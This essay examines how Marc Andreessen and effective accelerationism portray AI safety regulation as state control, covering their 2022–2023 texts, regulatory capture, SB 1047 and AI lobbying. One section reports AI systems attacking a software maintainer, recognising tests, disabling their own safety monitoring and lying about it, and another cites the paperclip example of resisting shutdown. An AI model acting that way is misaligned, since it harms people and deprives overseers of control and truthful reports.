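# Marc Andreessen and effective accelerationism on AI safety regulation as state control

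## The two authors, their texts and the dispute of 2023

The investor Marc Andreessen and the founders of effective accelerationism hold that regulating artificial intelligence (AI) to prevent human extinction leads to state control. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement whose supporters want technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, helped found it online in 2022. In essays and posts from 2022 and 2023, he and Andreessen argued separately against safety advocates, who want restrictions or rules on AI to prevent a catastrophe.

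The dispute centres on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many safety advocates expect such a catastrophe to come from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Their opponents often call them doomers, a word for people who think advanced AI may well kill everyone. Statism is the view that the state should direct economic and social life, and Andreessen uses the word only to condemn.

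### The authors

Andreessen co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, in 1993 and later co-founded Netscape, which made the first commercial one. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm invests in AI companies, and he is open about this interest. Andreessen (2023) closes *Why AI Will Save the World* by promising that he and his firm will back as many AI engineers as they can.

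Verdon is a Canadian who trained in mathematics and physics and contributed to Google's software for machine learning on quantum computers. Lonsdale says in the podcast interview *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* that Verdon led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects. Verdon then founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI hardware. Few people connected him with Beff Jezos until 1 December 2023, when Forbes published Baker-White's (2023) *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* Fortune (2023) reported at the end of that month that Extropic had still been operating in stealth. So when Andreessen praised the Beff Jezos account in October 2023, hardly any of his readers could have known that its owner ran an AI hardware company.

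### What they were answering

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought AI to public attention, and in the spring of 2023 people in the field issued a series of warnings. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. If they did not stop quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. It also called for new regulatory authorities for AI and official tracking of large pools of computing power. The letter had 27,565 signatories by 5 May.

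Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, replied in TIME on 29 March that a pause was not enough. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with airstrikes on rogue data centres as a last resort.

On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. But IBM's Christina Montgomery testified against a new agency and preferred rules that depend on how a customer uses AI, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023).

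Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories.

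Andreessen's June essay appeared a week after that. Its passage on the "true believers in killer AI" links to Yudkowsky's article and to a newspaper report on the pause letter. Andreessen writes of chief executives who stand to profit from regulatory barriers, but he does not name Altman. E/acc's quarrel began earlier. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's announcement to a tweet by Beff Jezos in May 2022 and explains its later popularity as a reaction to technologists worrying in public about their own work.

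### *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, July 2022

Verdon, still under his pseudonym, and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, set out the movement's ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They call this list of points, written in the vocabulary of physics, "quickly put together". They start from a thermodynamic account of how life arises, treat capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to where they are useful, and conclude that nobody can steer such a system well from the centre. They use regulation as an example, writing that over-regulating a technology suppresses variety and so slows progress. When something new appears, they argue, it is better to let the market find out what it is good for.

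They wrote this months before ChatGPT was released, and it does not address any bill or agency. Their opponents are the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members treat the danger from AI as a top priority. The list closes with replies to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". These replies do little to reassure anyone worried about humanity in particular. The authors profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and they expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms in order to spread to the stars.

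### *Why AI Will Save the World*, 6 June 2023

a16z published Andreessen's essay on its own website. It opens with the benefits he expects, from a patient tutor for every child to faster science, and asks why the public conversation is so fearful. His answer is that a moral panic is under way and that some of those who feed it stand to gain, an argument he borrows from the history of Prohibition. He then takes up five supposed risks in turn.

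1. *AI will kill us all.* Andreessen calls this a category error. AI is mathematics and code that people own and control; it is not alive, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone.
2. *AI will ruin society* by producing hate speech and misinformation. He replies that any system for suppressing such output will expand without limit, as he believes content moderation did on social media.
3. *AI will take all the jobs.* This assumes a fixed amount of work to share out. In his account, machines raise productivity, prices fall, and people spend what they save on new things that other people must make.
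4. *AI will bring crippling inequality.* The owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everybody, he argues, and so the gains spread. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and worked down to cheaper models.
5. *AI will help bad people do bad things.* This one he accepts.

To counter misuse of AI, Andreessen proposes that the police and courts enforce existing law, under which hacking, theft, terrorism and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and that defenders use AI themselves, for instance in cyberdefence and biological defence. He does not think AI could be banned without intolerable consequences.

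Beyond these five risks, Andreessen writes that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not. He says China wants the technology for controlling its population. This concern shapes the plan at the end of his essay. He wants large companies and start-ups to build AI as fast as they can, with no government-protected cartel for the large companies and no government help for the start-ups. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. But he also wants governments to work with private firms on defence against misuse and, alongside industry and science, to put their "full power" behind American and Western AI. He opposes giving the state authority to hold AI back, but does not object to its helping AI advance.

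Andreessen's use of "AI alignment" can mislead readers. He says that people who worry about social harms such as offensive speech use this term, and that "AI safety" was the term of those who fear extinction. But researchers who fear extinction also use "alignment", to mean the work of preventing misalignment, and so do e/acc's founders. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord complaining about tweets that claim e/acc "doesn't want people to work on alignment". He called that work valuable reliability engineering. Andreessen's attack on "alignment" is therefore an attack on speech codes, and mostly doesn't address the technical work.

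### *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, 16 October 2023

Four months later, Andreessen (2023) widened the subject to technology as a whole in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He covers markets, energy, abundance and a future population of 50 billion, and he states his claims far more often than he argues for them. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" and called the piece an apostolic credo.

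In a short passage on AI, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented if nobody had stopped it from existing are "a form of murder". 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, is narrower than his claim, since he does not mention regulation there and the claim would also cover a voluntary pause.

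The passage most relevant to state control is headed "The Enemy". Among the enemies Andreessen names are "statism, authoritarianism, collectivism, central planning, socialism", along with corruption, monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. He also names "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" and the Precautionary Principle, which is roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it to be safe. He blames that principle for the failure to build more nuclear power stations. He says a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology for six decades under a dozen names. He lists existential risk first, and sustainability and tech ethics further down.

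He prefaces this with "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." That is a change from June, when he questioned the motives of safety advocates at length. He now describes people who hold the bad ideas as "captured" by them, and proposes to explain to them that their fears are groundless. He also calls the doctrine a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and it is hard to see how a text that lists socialism and central planning as enemies could avoid being political. The firm, a16z, has not withdrawn the essay, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast in which the two discuss it.

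### Andreessen and e/acc

Andreessen was an ally of the movement, not its founder. By the summer of 2023 he had put "e/acc" in his social media profile, as had Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. In the manifesto he professes a belief in "accelerationism", without the word "effective", and in place of footnotes he lists "patron saints" for the reader to study. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first and second only because the list is alphabetical, with the account names sorted ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith, but including them is a plain endorsement. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes the manifesto in retrospect as the formal statement of a position that such accounts had already popularized.

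Despite the endorsement, Andreessen's reply to the safety advocates is hard to reconcile with that of Verdon and bayeslord. Andreessen answers the fear of extinction by saying that AI is a tool without aims, and in October he insists that the machines work for us and that we will always be their masters. Verdon and bayeslord expect higher forms of intelligence to win out because evolution favours them, and they regard attachment to the human form as a prejudice that later ages will see much as we see the belief that the sun goes round the earth.

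### Which charge is in which text

The accusations against safety advocates are also unevenly spread.

| Charge | July 2022 notes | June 2023 essay | October 2023 manifesto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates form a cult | Absent | Argued at length: "AI risk" has "developed into a cult" | Absent |
| Regulation will serve established firms | Absent | Argued at length, as "regulatory capture" | "Regulatory capture" listed as an enemy, with no argument about AI |
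| Opponents want deceleration | "Proponents of deceleration" | Absent | "Deceleration" listed as an enemy |
| Central or state control | "Top-down control" fails | Stopping AI would take "totalitarian oppression"; "thought police" threaten its speech | "Statism" and "central planning" listed as enemies |

The last row holds several different claims. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes a complaint about competence, that control from the centre does not work. Andreessen's complaint in June, under his fifth heading, is about liberty. He thinks that banning AI to keep criminals from using it would take an oppressive world government watching every computer. Under his first heading, extinction, he objects that the believers offer no testable hypothesis and that their precautions might require violence on a large scale. None of the three texts contains a step-by-step argument that a rule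 against extinction risk, such as a licence for the largest models, would lead to a state that controls economic and social life, so readers have had to put that argument together from the parts.

"Decel", short for decelerationist, does not appear in any of them either. It is the e/acc movement's hostile word for anyone who wants AI development slowed or restricted, and it comes from posts on Twitter. According to Fortune, people who want to slow AI down for humanity's safety were a favourite target there.

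## The charges of cult and regulatory capture

Andreessen calls the people who expect AI to kill everyone a "cult". He argues that AI has no goals because it is not alive, that these people have no testable hypothesis, and that motives rather than evidence must therefore explain their beliefs. He writes that questioning motives is something he "would normally not do", but that he makes an exception because the position is so unscientific and extreme. His charge of regulatory capture does not depend on this argument, since he makes it even against reformers who are sincere and even where they are right.

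### Goals without life

Andreessen argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and that nothing similar has shaped AI. But when safety advocates say a system has a goal, they mean that it chooses actions according to how well they serve some outcome, and finds another route when one is blocked. A system can do this without being alive or having wishes or feelings. Chess programs have done it for decades. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to make its expected total score as large as possible.

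A system can also score well in ways its programmers would hate. The venture capital firm Point Nine, which invests in AI start-ups and agrees with everything Andreessen writes about the benefits of AI, repeats the field's stock example in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. An AI whose only aim is to make paperclips might turn all available matter into paperclips, including people, without hating anyone. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could then make no more paperclips. The usual answer to Andreessen's point about evolution is that a drive to survive could follow in this way from almost any other aim.

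The paperclip story cannot show whether real systems acquire aims of that kind. Andreessen argues that they can't, rather than that they don't or that engineers would notice in time. Yet in his passage on speech he predicts that AI will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world". If he is right about that, a fault in a system that nobody would call alive could do enormous damage.

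Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of Andreessen's outlook, replied in *The Dial of Progress* (2023). He pictures a single dial that governs how freely people can build things, from housing to energy to AI, and would turn it all the way up. He grants that calling for restrictions in one field tends in practice to strengthen restrictions everywhere, but he still finds Andreessen's arguments "bizarrely poor". He thinks this is because Andreessen believes the public cannot keep a narrow exception for extinction in mind, and so treats every admission of danger as opposition to progress. That may well be true, but it is a guess about motive, like Andreessen's own theory.

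### What would show danger

Andreessen asks believers in AI extinction risk what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. These are fair questions. Nobody can test the extinction claim, or a claim about all-out nuclear war, by waiting to see, but the extinction claim rests on smaller claims that people can test. Safety advocates predict that systems trained by current methods will sometimes pursue goals their developers did not intend, that they will sometimes deceive people in doing so, and that greater capability alone will not fix this. If developers built more and more capable agents and these failures disappeared, even when the agents had no sign that anyone was watching, the case for extinction risk would be much weaker.

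Two cases from 2026 are relevant to those predictions. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted. It also replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately, the same model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

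The other case comes from OpenAI. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

So systems that are not alive can work towards goals nobody gave them, by means that include deception, and the idea Andreessen calls a category error is not one. Extinction is a much larger claim, because it would take a system able to defeat sustained human efforts to stop it, and neither case comes near to that. The cases also don't establish that the model had a lasting aim of its own, as opposed to pushing too hard at the task in front of it. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less, which a sceptic would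 expect as engineers fix faults. However, their output more often included statements that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may be that they recognise tests better.

### Motives and millenarianism

Andreessen offers three explanations for the belief. To explain people who build AI while warning about it, he quotes John von Neumann's remark on Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He says professional safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". He describes the rest as members of a cult whose donors until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and compares it to Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family.

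Oppenheimer is an odd example to choose, because he could claim credit by confessing guilt only if the bomb really was that destructive. Salaries explain some careers but not Geoffrey Hinton's. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Andreessen's essay links to the news of it. Even a real motive doesn't show whether the claim is true. People who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. When listeners have only the speaker's word to go on, a motive is a reason to look for other evidence.

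To support the charge of cult, Andreessen quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of the world, and adds references to AI in square brackets.

| Part of the definition | What Andreessen inserts | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A group expects a fundamental transformation of society | AI arrives and brings utopia, dystopia or the end of the world | Yes, but it fits Andreessen too, who thinks AI may be the best thing civilisation has made |
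| Only dramatic events can change the world | Bans on AI, airstrikes on data centres, nuclear strikes | In part for Yudkowsky's TIME article; not for the one-sentence extinction statement |
| The devout bring the change about, or survive it | Nothing | Poorly: if AI kills everyone, it kills the believers |
| A purified world follows, and believers have their reward | A world of AI bans, in which others admit the believers were right | Poorly: he has to shrink the reward to being proved right |

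He also writes of "a full panoply of cult behaviors" but lists none. He does not name a leader whom members obey or describe what happens to people who leave, details that would distinguish a cult from a group of people who share an alarming opinion.

David Karpf, a political communication scholar on the other side of politics from Andreessen, distrusts the AI industry and would like to see it slowed. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, a post of 10 September, Karpf (2026) says that nearly all of the AI safety community belongs to the Rationalists, an online movement devoted to clearer reasoning, and compares its place in Silicon Valley to Scientology's in Hollywood. He writes that members find their careers, fortunes and partners through it and have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions, which he does not doubt they sincerely hold.

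That is a good reason to discount agreement among people who all know each other. It is weaker against Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who made their names in machine learning outside that community and long before it existed. Karpf's response to Jacob Coxon also shows how hard it is to refute a theory about motives. Coxon had just quit a well-paid job at Anthropic to deliver a warning, and Karpf predicts that he will have another job in AI safety within a week. If taking a salary and giving it up both count as evidence of self-interest, nothing people do could clear them of the charge.

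The two versions of the charge also differ on what the cult wants. Andreessen says its members want the state to ban AI. Karpf says they think they are cleverer than everyone else and would leave the industry to regulate itself. That is hard to reconcile with the open letter of March 2023, which called for new regulators. Karpf concludes that opponents should fight the building of data centres and avoid relying on insiders as allies, so someone can think safety advocates are a cult and still want AI slowed down.

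### Baptists and bootleggers

The regulatory capture charge comes from economics. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, set out the idea in 1983 in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, an article in the magazine *Regulation*. His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers wanted them too, because they profited from having no legal competition on Sundays.

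Yandle wanted to understand why regulators so often wrote costly and clumsy rules. He stopped assuming that they were trying and failing to keep costs down, and asked who gained from the rules as written. His model is therefore about the form a rule takes and who benefits from it, not about whether alcohol is harmful.

Andreessen moves the story to national Prohibition in the 1920s and gives it a bleaker ending, in which the bootleggers "win" and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. In AI, he says, the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more as a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors", safe from start-ups and open-source software. He then extends the word to anyone paid to "foster AI panic" by a university, think tank or campaign group. But Yandle's bootlegger profits from a restriction because it removes his competitors, and someone paid to argue is closer to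 a paid preacher. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links offered as evidence of such people and found Stanford researchers who had reported benefits of AI as well as dangers.

Andreessen's example from recent history is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. He writes that reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail" in the 2008 crisis, but that the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. They are larger, but that does not show that the act caused their growth. Some of it came from takeovers in 2008, before the act, such as JPMorgan Chase's purchases of Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual. The big banks also lobbied against important parts of the law, which put stricter capital and supervision requirements on them than on small banks. His case is stronger on compliance costs, which a large bank can spread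 over far more business than a small one can.

Andreessen's best evidence from AI in June 2023 was that Sam Altman had asked three weeks earlier for an agency to license the most capable systems. This is close to Yandle's pattern, because a leading firm was asking for a rule that its future rivals would have to satisfy before they could compete.

### A test case: California's SB 1047

The next year, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which in its final form applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered companies that spent over $10 million adapting such a model. Developers of covered models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down while they controlled it, hire outside auditors every year and report serious incidents. The state attorney general could have sued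 a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill did not require a licence, and it would have placed no obligations on start-ups that trained smaller models or built products on someone else's.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although on Andreessen's account the largest developers should have welcomed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned a company the bill would have covered, supported it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

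a16z was among the bill's loudest opponents. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener that the bill would burden start-ups because of its "arbitrary and shifting thresholds". From 2027 a state agency could indeed have changed the threshold for computing operations. The $100 million floor would have stayed, apart from adjustments for inflation, and few start-ups come anywhere near it. The firm had a better argument about supply. Many small companies build on models that Meta and others release for anyone to download, and if liability made Meta stop, they would suffer without ever being covered themselves.

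SB 1047 fits the Baptists-and-bootleggers model poorly. An arm of the Center for AI Safety, a Baptist in the model's terms, co-sponsored the bill, but most of the firms the model casts as bootleggers fought it. Auditors would have gained some business, and Anthropic might have hoped that rivals would have to match precautions it already took, but neither effect would have created a cartel. OpenAI's record suggests that the form of the rule matters most. Altman proposed licensing, which keeps newcomers out, while his company opposed a bill that imposed duties and legal liability on the firms already leading the field.

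### Andreessen Horowitz under the same test

Firms can also profit from the absence of rules, and they too need a respectable reason for opposing them. a16z gave its reason in July 2024 in *The Little Tech Agenda*, where Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) say that bad government policy is now the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for start-ups. They argue that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by getting laws that newcomers cannot satisfy. They promise to support politicians of either party who back start-ups and to oppose those who do not, and they say the firm takes no part in other political fights.

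The largest such effort is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. According to Citation Needed's tracker, an affiliated group called Build American AI campaigns against stricter AI regulation and does not have to disclose its donors.

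Brockman's involvement is awkward for the Little Tech argument. In 2024 the partners described incumbents as the enemy of start-ups, but in this campaign they are pooling money with the president of one of the world's largest AI developers.

The network wants a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. The Washington news outlet NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own laws. It reports that attempts to limit those laws failed twice in Congress in 2025 because both parties opposed the attempts. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group critical of a16z, says the firm then successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws, and that its former partners have taken important government posts. Andreessen sits on the President's Council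 of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*.

a16z replies that it speaks for companies too small to speak for themselves. A start-up cannot afford lawyers for fifty different sets of state rules, while Google can. That is a serious point about compliance costs, and it is the same one that gives his Dodd-Frank example its force. But a16z owns stakes in those start-ups, so speaking for them and serving its own interest come to the same thing. Johnston lists 18 investments that lax rules would help, including Doublespeed, which uses thousands of real phones to run fake social media accounts for advertisers. Robert Wright makes the general point in Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* with Upton Sinclair's line about the difficulty of getting a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. This is Andreessen's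 "paid to be doomers" turned round, and it proves as little. a16z's interest is a reason to check its claims about start-ups, which may still be true.

Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, also has corporate money, with significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic is a leading developer paying for a campaign to regulate its own industry, which makes it a better candidate for the bootlegger's part than anyone in the fight over SB 1047, at least if the rules it wants would cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic.

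The two networks backed opposite sides in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", despite $4.8 million in support from super PACs linked to Leading the Future.

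Stan puts total spending by AI super PACs of both camps at $79 million across 68 seats, and reports that most of the Republicans whom either camp backed in the closest races lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, combined the cryptocurrency and AI super PACs and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, points to voters' anger about data centres, so the results should not be read as a judgement on the risk of extinction. The money has given a16z access and attention, but it won few close elections in 2026.

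On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. The cartel Andreessen describes needs a government to build the barriers, whereas the subscribers describe firms that restrained themselves without any law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The companies risk breaking competition law if they agree on precautions privately, but they look like bootleggers if they ask the state for permission.

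## The word "decel" and the e/acc case against central control

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord argue that even honest regulators would fail, because nobody at the centre can understand or steer something as complicated as an economy. They also argue that civilisation should grow because the laws of physics favour growth. Neither argument depends on the other. A person can distrust regulators without thinking that physics has any bearing on ethics, and someone who accepts the argument from physics could still want a powerful state if it built power stations faster.

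### Physics as a guide to what is good

The argument about value begins with the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies how lifelike order could arise in ordinary matter. Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or fuel. England proposed that a group of atoms with a steady supply of free energy can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing it and giving it off as heat, because a change that gives off heat is hard to undo. He called this dissipative adaptation.

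Verdon and bayeslord treat evolution as a special case, since living things that copy themselves use up free energy faster. They see intelligence as a quicker form of the same process because it lets an organism find new resources within its own lifetime. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many people, which also compete for resources under capitalism. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes Verdon, as Beff Jezos, calling what e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

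The physics does not support the conclusion Verdon and bayeslord draw from it. England built on a result that compares the chance of a process happening with the chance of the same process running backwards. The ratio between the two grows exponentially with the heat released, which is why a burnt log does not put itself back together. From this they infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, but the result does not rank different futures by how much free energy matter captures. What happens also depends on which changes are easy to start. A forest would release its energy much faster by burning, yet it can stand for centuries if nothing sets it alight.

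Even if the physics were right, it would describe what tends to happen, and facts about what happens cannot by themselves show what ought to happen, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century. A reader commenting on the e/acc post made the same point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants the nutrients in her body back.

Verdon answered this kind of criticism in a 2026 interview with Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University who shares much of his outlook. He said that capturing free energy is a better measure of progress than happiness because it can be derived from physics, whereas suffering is not objective. In his view, pleasure and pain are only rough signals of an organism's chances of survival, and a society that maximised pleasure would end up with slot machines, drugs and virtual reality.

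Many philosophers would agree with him about pleasure, but a quantity can be objective without being worth having. Nobody wants to maximise the mass of a civilisation, for example, though it is also objective. His own measure also leads to a version of the slot machine, since machines could capture all the energy of a star with nobody there to enjoy it.

His slogan "accelerate or die" is a prediction that people who refuse new technology will lose out to those who adopt it, and it does not depend on the ethics. He also told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress, so it is puzzling that he campaigns so hard against people who would like to. His answer is that they can still cause a great deal of suffering and oppression along the way.

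### Human replacement

Critics accuse Verdon of being willing to see humanity disappear, a dispute that is partly about what counts as extinction. In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz described the economist Robin Hanson, who expects machines to succeed biological humans, as expecting human extinction. Hanson objected in the comments, asking whether our ancestors of a million years ago are "extinct" because we are so different from them. Mowshowitz changed the wording to say that he would consider such a replacement extinction, while Hanson would consider the machines our descendants. But our ancestors lived out their lives and left children, which is very different from machines killing or displacing everyone alive.

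Mowshowitz went further in December 2023, after Forbes had identified Verdon. He wrote that Verdon supports actions he thinks are likely to kill everyone, and believes this would be good. Yudkowsky read Verdon similarly and could not see what the two of them would debate, since they seemed to agree on what would happen and differ only on whether it was terrible.

Readers who defended Verdon quoted the 2022 notes, including the passage on moving "the light of consciousness/intelligence" into non-biological forms. They also quoted Verdon and bayeslord's claim that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligence, which thinks without being conscious, because evolution will favour the conscious kind. These passages show that Verdon does care whether anyone is there to experience the future, but not that he would mind if no humans were there.

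His later statements about humanity's future are mixed. In December 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he wanted people to increase their capabilities and become "formidable as humans", so that no AI or alien civilisation could displace them, according to the transcript on LZN's Blog (2026). In 2026 he said that he hoped for a symbiosis in which AI helps people to live longer and become more intelligent. But when Hsu told him that for some people nothing could make up for the loss of humanity, he called this an understandable product of evolution and asked them to take a more detached view. He said that people who stay as they are will gradually die out, that others will change their genes or merge with machines, that some machines will have no tie to humans, and that he is "at peace" with all of it.

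It is fairer to say that Verdon gives human survival no special priority over the survival of intelligence in general than to say that he wants everyone dead. His view is still very different from that of safety advocates and most other people.

Not everyone who uses the label holds this view. Mowshowitz wrote that perhaps 15% of the people willing to put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorse Verdon's position. He attributed this figure to surveys but did not describe them, and a poll of people who display a slogan on Twitter is unlikely to be representative. The figure is best treated as a guess that most people who use the label disagree with Verdon.

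### Steering from the centre

A person who rejects e/acc's cosmology could still accept its argument against central control. Verdon and bayeslord write that regulators predict the effects of a rule with simple models, which leave out most of its consequences. They argue that the economy is chaotic, meaning that small differences can grow into large ones, and that officials see only part of it because information gets lost on the way up. Total surveillance would not solve this, since officials would still have to reduce what they saw to something a person can put into words. Whoever corrupts the top of a hierarchy also controls everything below it. Planners also tend to make things uniform so that they are easier to control, which removes the variety a society needs when conditions change.

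In his manifesto, Andreessen relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem. Hayek argued in 1945 that the facts a planner would need are scattered among millions of people, and that many are local, short-lived or hard to express. Prices let people act on such facts without knowing them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin goes up, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without hearing about the mine. Andreessen concludes that the centre "knows nothing" and that central planning is bound to fail.

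The history of planned economies gives Hayek a good deal of support. But his argument is about deciding what to produce and how, and it works because prices carry the information needed for those decisions. Prices leave out harm to people who are not part of the sale. Hayek accepted this, and wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that a state could ban poisonous substances, or require precautions in their use, without damaging competition. The risk that an AI system might kill everyone is an extreme case of a harm missing from the price, and no insurer could pay out afterwards.

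The strength of both arguments depends on how much a regulator has to know. An official who sets the output of every factory needs almost all the knowledge Hayek described, whereas one who bans lead in petrol needs to know only that lead is poisonous and that engines can run without it. Verdon has moved some way towards this view. He told John Greer, a film-maker who asked the later questions in Hsu's interview, that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important. He argued that because only a few bits of information can reach the top, only a few bits of control should come back down, as when the US central bank sets a single interest rate. He said that some AI regulation might be acceptable, but that no current proposal has the right scope. Developers are building AI without waiting to understand how it works, but he said it is best to have no regulation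 until people do understand it.

### Fisher's theorem

Verdon and bayeslord cite the geneticist Ronald Fisher to argue that variety speeds up adaptation. They write that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fisher's theorem is narrower: the rate at which natural selection increases mean fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. Fitness is the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave. Additive variance is the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on, found by adding up the effects of single genes.

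Suppose half the organisms in a population leave 0.5 times the average number of offspring, the other half leave 1.5 times the average, and the young inherit their parents' fitness exactly. Each half is 0.5 away from the average of 1, so the variance in fitness is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. In the next generation, the more fertile type makes up three quarters of the population, and mean fitness is (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.75 × 1.5) = 1.25, an increase equal to the variance.

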